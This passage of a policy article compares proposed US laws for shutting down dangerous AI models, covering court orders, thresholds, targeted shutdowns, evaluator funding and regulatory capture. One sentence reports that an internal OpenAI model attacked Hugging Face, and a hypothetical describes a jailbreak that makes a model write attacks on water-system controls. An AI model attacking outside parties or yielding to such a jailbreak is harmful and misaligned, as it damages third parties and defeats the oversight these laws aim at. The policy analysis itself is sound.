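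The argument for a court starts from distrust of the executive branch. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously and doesn't trust the executive branch might still prefer weaker shutdown powers (quoted by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). A president who dislikes a particular AI company could easily abuse stronger powers, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that a realistic concern.

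Going to court can also be quick. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. If releasing a model is speech, *Freedman* is another reason to put the burden of going to court on the government.

A court order therefore seems the better default, provided judges are available at night and can see classified evidence. Congress could also let the Secretary act alone for three days and require a judge's approval after that. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days is a long time for a company to lose a product without a judge's approval.

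### Release only, or training too?

A release is easy to identify, while training happens in private and sometimes produces abilities that nobody predicted. A power to block only releases also interferes less with research, including research on safeguards. But that power wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's internal model from attacking Hugging Face. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, and its independent checks on the largest developers also cover internal use.

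Amodei described two ways the law could slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. According to CyberScoop, he prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, could decide when a pause is necessary.

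His preferred rule is harder to enforce. Officials can count computing operations, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to forecast its abilities, or test it at intervals during training and be ready to stop the run partway. They would need inspectors inside the company to do that, which Amodei also proposes.

### Numbers or judgement?

With fixed thresholds, a company knows in advance what could lead to a shutdown, and officials have a harder time inventing an emergency. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion resemble those in California's SB 53, so developers already know them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident reported by the leading laboratories has come near either figure. That alone doesn't make the thresholds defective, since officials are supposed to act before the damage occurs.

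These numbers measure the size of a disaster but not its probability, which is a weakness. Suppose one model is certain to help cause 40 deaths, and another has a 1% chance of helping to cause 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 40 for the first and 10 for the second. Yet only the second could meet the threshold of 50, and only if a 1% risk counts as "material". The FRONTIER Act also counts each incident separately, so ten attacks that each did $500 million of damage wouldn't qualify, despite totaling $5 billion.

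An official with more discretion could respond sensibly to both examples, but could also call almost anything a "serious risk". A reasonable compromise is to keep the numerical thresholds for emergency orders and give officials milder powers, such as requiring a repair, for risks that fall below them. This is close to what Fathom wants.

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold, with adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to show that they can handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. They would measure a model's intelligence partly by perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. Officials also couldn't tell from a perplexity score whether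 a model can attack a power grid. UA.News reports that OpenAI didn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

### All of the model or part of it?

Anthropic told Newsom that it opposes requiring a switch that turns off an entire model, CNA reported. It would rather disable one problematic agent or cut off one customer, which it considers more effective. The model's many other users, such as a hospital that relies on it for patient records, could then keep using it.

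However, a targeted measure works only if the developer knows what to target. If a thousand agents are attacking other companies and nobody can identify them, shutting everything down may be the only quick option. Developers of hosted models can largely do this already. Anthropic, for example, disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers within hours.

The two House bills allow both approaches. A FRONTIER order can apply to particular people, uses or means of access. The Kill Switch Act requires a response "proportionate" to the incident and directs officials to consider steps such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version. Neither bill requires officials to try the narrowest effective measure first.

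No shutdown mechanism would work on model weights that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but not an unrelated person who has a copy of the weights.

### Who should pay the evaluators?

Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Truthout calls this a conflict of interest. An evaluator paid regardless of the result may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.

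The alternative is for the state to do the testing or pay for it, but CAISSI is short of money. The June discussion draft would have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Government evaluators can also face political pressure, just as private ones face commercial pressure, and the extra funding would not have addressed that.

The FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators to make them more reliable. The Commerce Department could revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator lost its independence or had approved models that turned out to have inadequate protection. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. But the bill would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

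It might be better to charge developers a fee and let the government assign the evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient firm.

### One failure under three proposals

Suppose a company launches a hosted model on Monday 1 March 2027. On Thursday, university researchers testing it find a jailbreak that makes it write working attacks on water companies' control systems. A coordinated attack could cause $2 billion in property damage. Nobody has used the jailbreak yet, and two rival models can do most of the same work. The company expects to have a fix ready on Tuesday 9 March.

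Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt the model on Thursday afternoon if he explained why there was no time for notice. The company would argue that its model gives no help that isn't "publicly available", since anyone can get similar help from its rivals. The government could reply that the bill's exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The bill doesn't settle who is right.

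If the Secretary won that argument, the company could finish its repair on 9 March and apply to have the order lifted. He would have to answer within 14 days, by 23 March. The model could therefore be offline for 19 days, the same length of time as Fable 5.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could do nothing on Thursday, because the researchers found the flaw in testing and it hasn't hurt anyone. If criminals used the flaw a week later and caused $150 million of damage, he could probably order a shutdown with no end date. Even then, the company might argue that the bill doesn't cover it, because the bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and a model launched in March 2027 earned nothing in 2026. A court would probably reject that argument and count revenue from the company's earlier models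 too.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need an evaluator's assessment and then a court order to block the model. If the evaluator took four days, the department could be in court on Monday 8 March, one day before the repair. The judge would probably ask how much an order would achieve when two rivals were selling something similar. She might refuse the order, or block only requests about water systems until Tuesday.

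So the same model could go offline on Thursday under the first bill, stay online until after an attack under the second, and perhaps never go offline under the third. If the rivals are as capable, Anthropic's draft works best here, because a shutdown would hurt customers and protect few water companies. If the rivals were much weaker, the attack could happen during the four-day assessment, and the FRONTIER Act would be better.

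### Are large companies writing rules to shut out rivals?

David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors, according to UA.News. Economists call this regulatory capture. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford lawyers and evaluators whose fees might ruin a start-up. In October, it emerged that Anthropic had written a bill.

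The proposed rules mostly exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires continuous independent assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its emergency orders could apply to smaller firms, but only those that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

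The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry. That is true of the wider debate, but it fits poorly with a bill that Anthropic circulated privately and the public learned about from a leak.

Many safety advocates complain instead that Anthropic's draft is too easy on Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who with a co-author argued for regulating AI developers as whole companies, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Cimino answered that Anthropic wants to override state laws only in return for a stronger national policy.

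The exemptions make the charge that the draft would shut out rivals fairly weak. Critics who call the draft too lenient have a better case, because every large developer would benefit from weaker state laws and from a government that needs a judge's permission to act. Anthropic could gain from both even if no start-ups were kept out.

### What has Congress done?

In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the June package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The eleven bills didn't include the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Senators left for their pre-election break without advancing their proposal.

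As of early December, Congress doesn't appear to have passed any law that lets officials block a dangerous model. Voters elected a new Democratic majority in November, after a campaign in which anger at AI and data centres played a large part. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has said AI regulation will be a top priority. Bills that don't become law by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A new bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.
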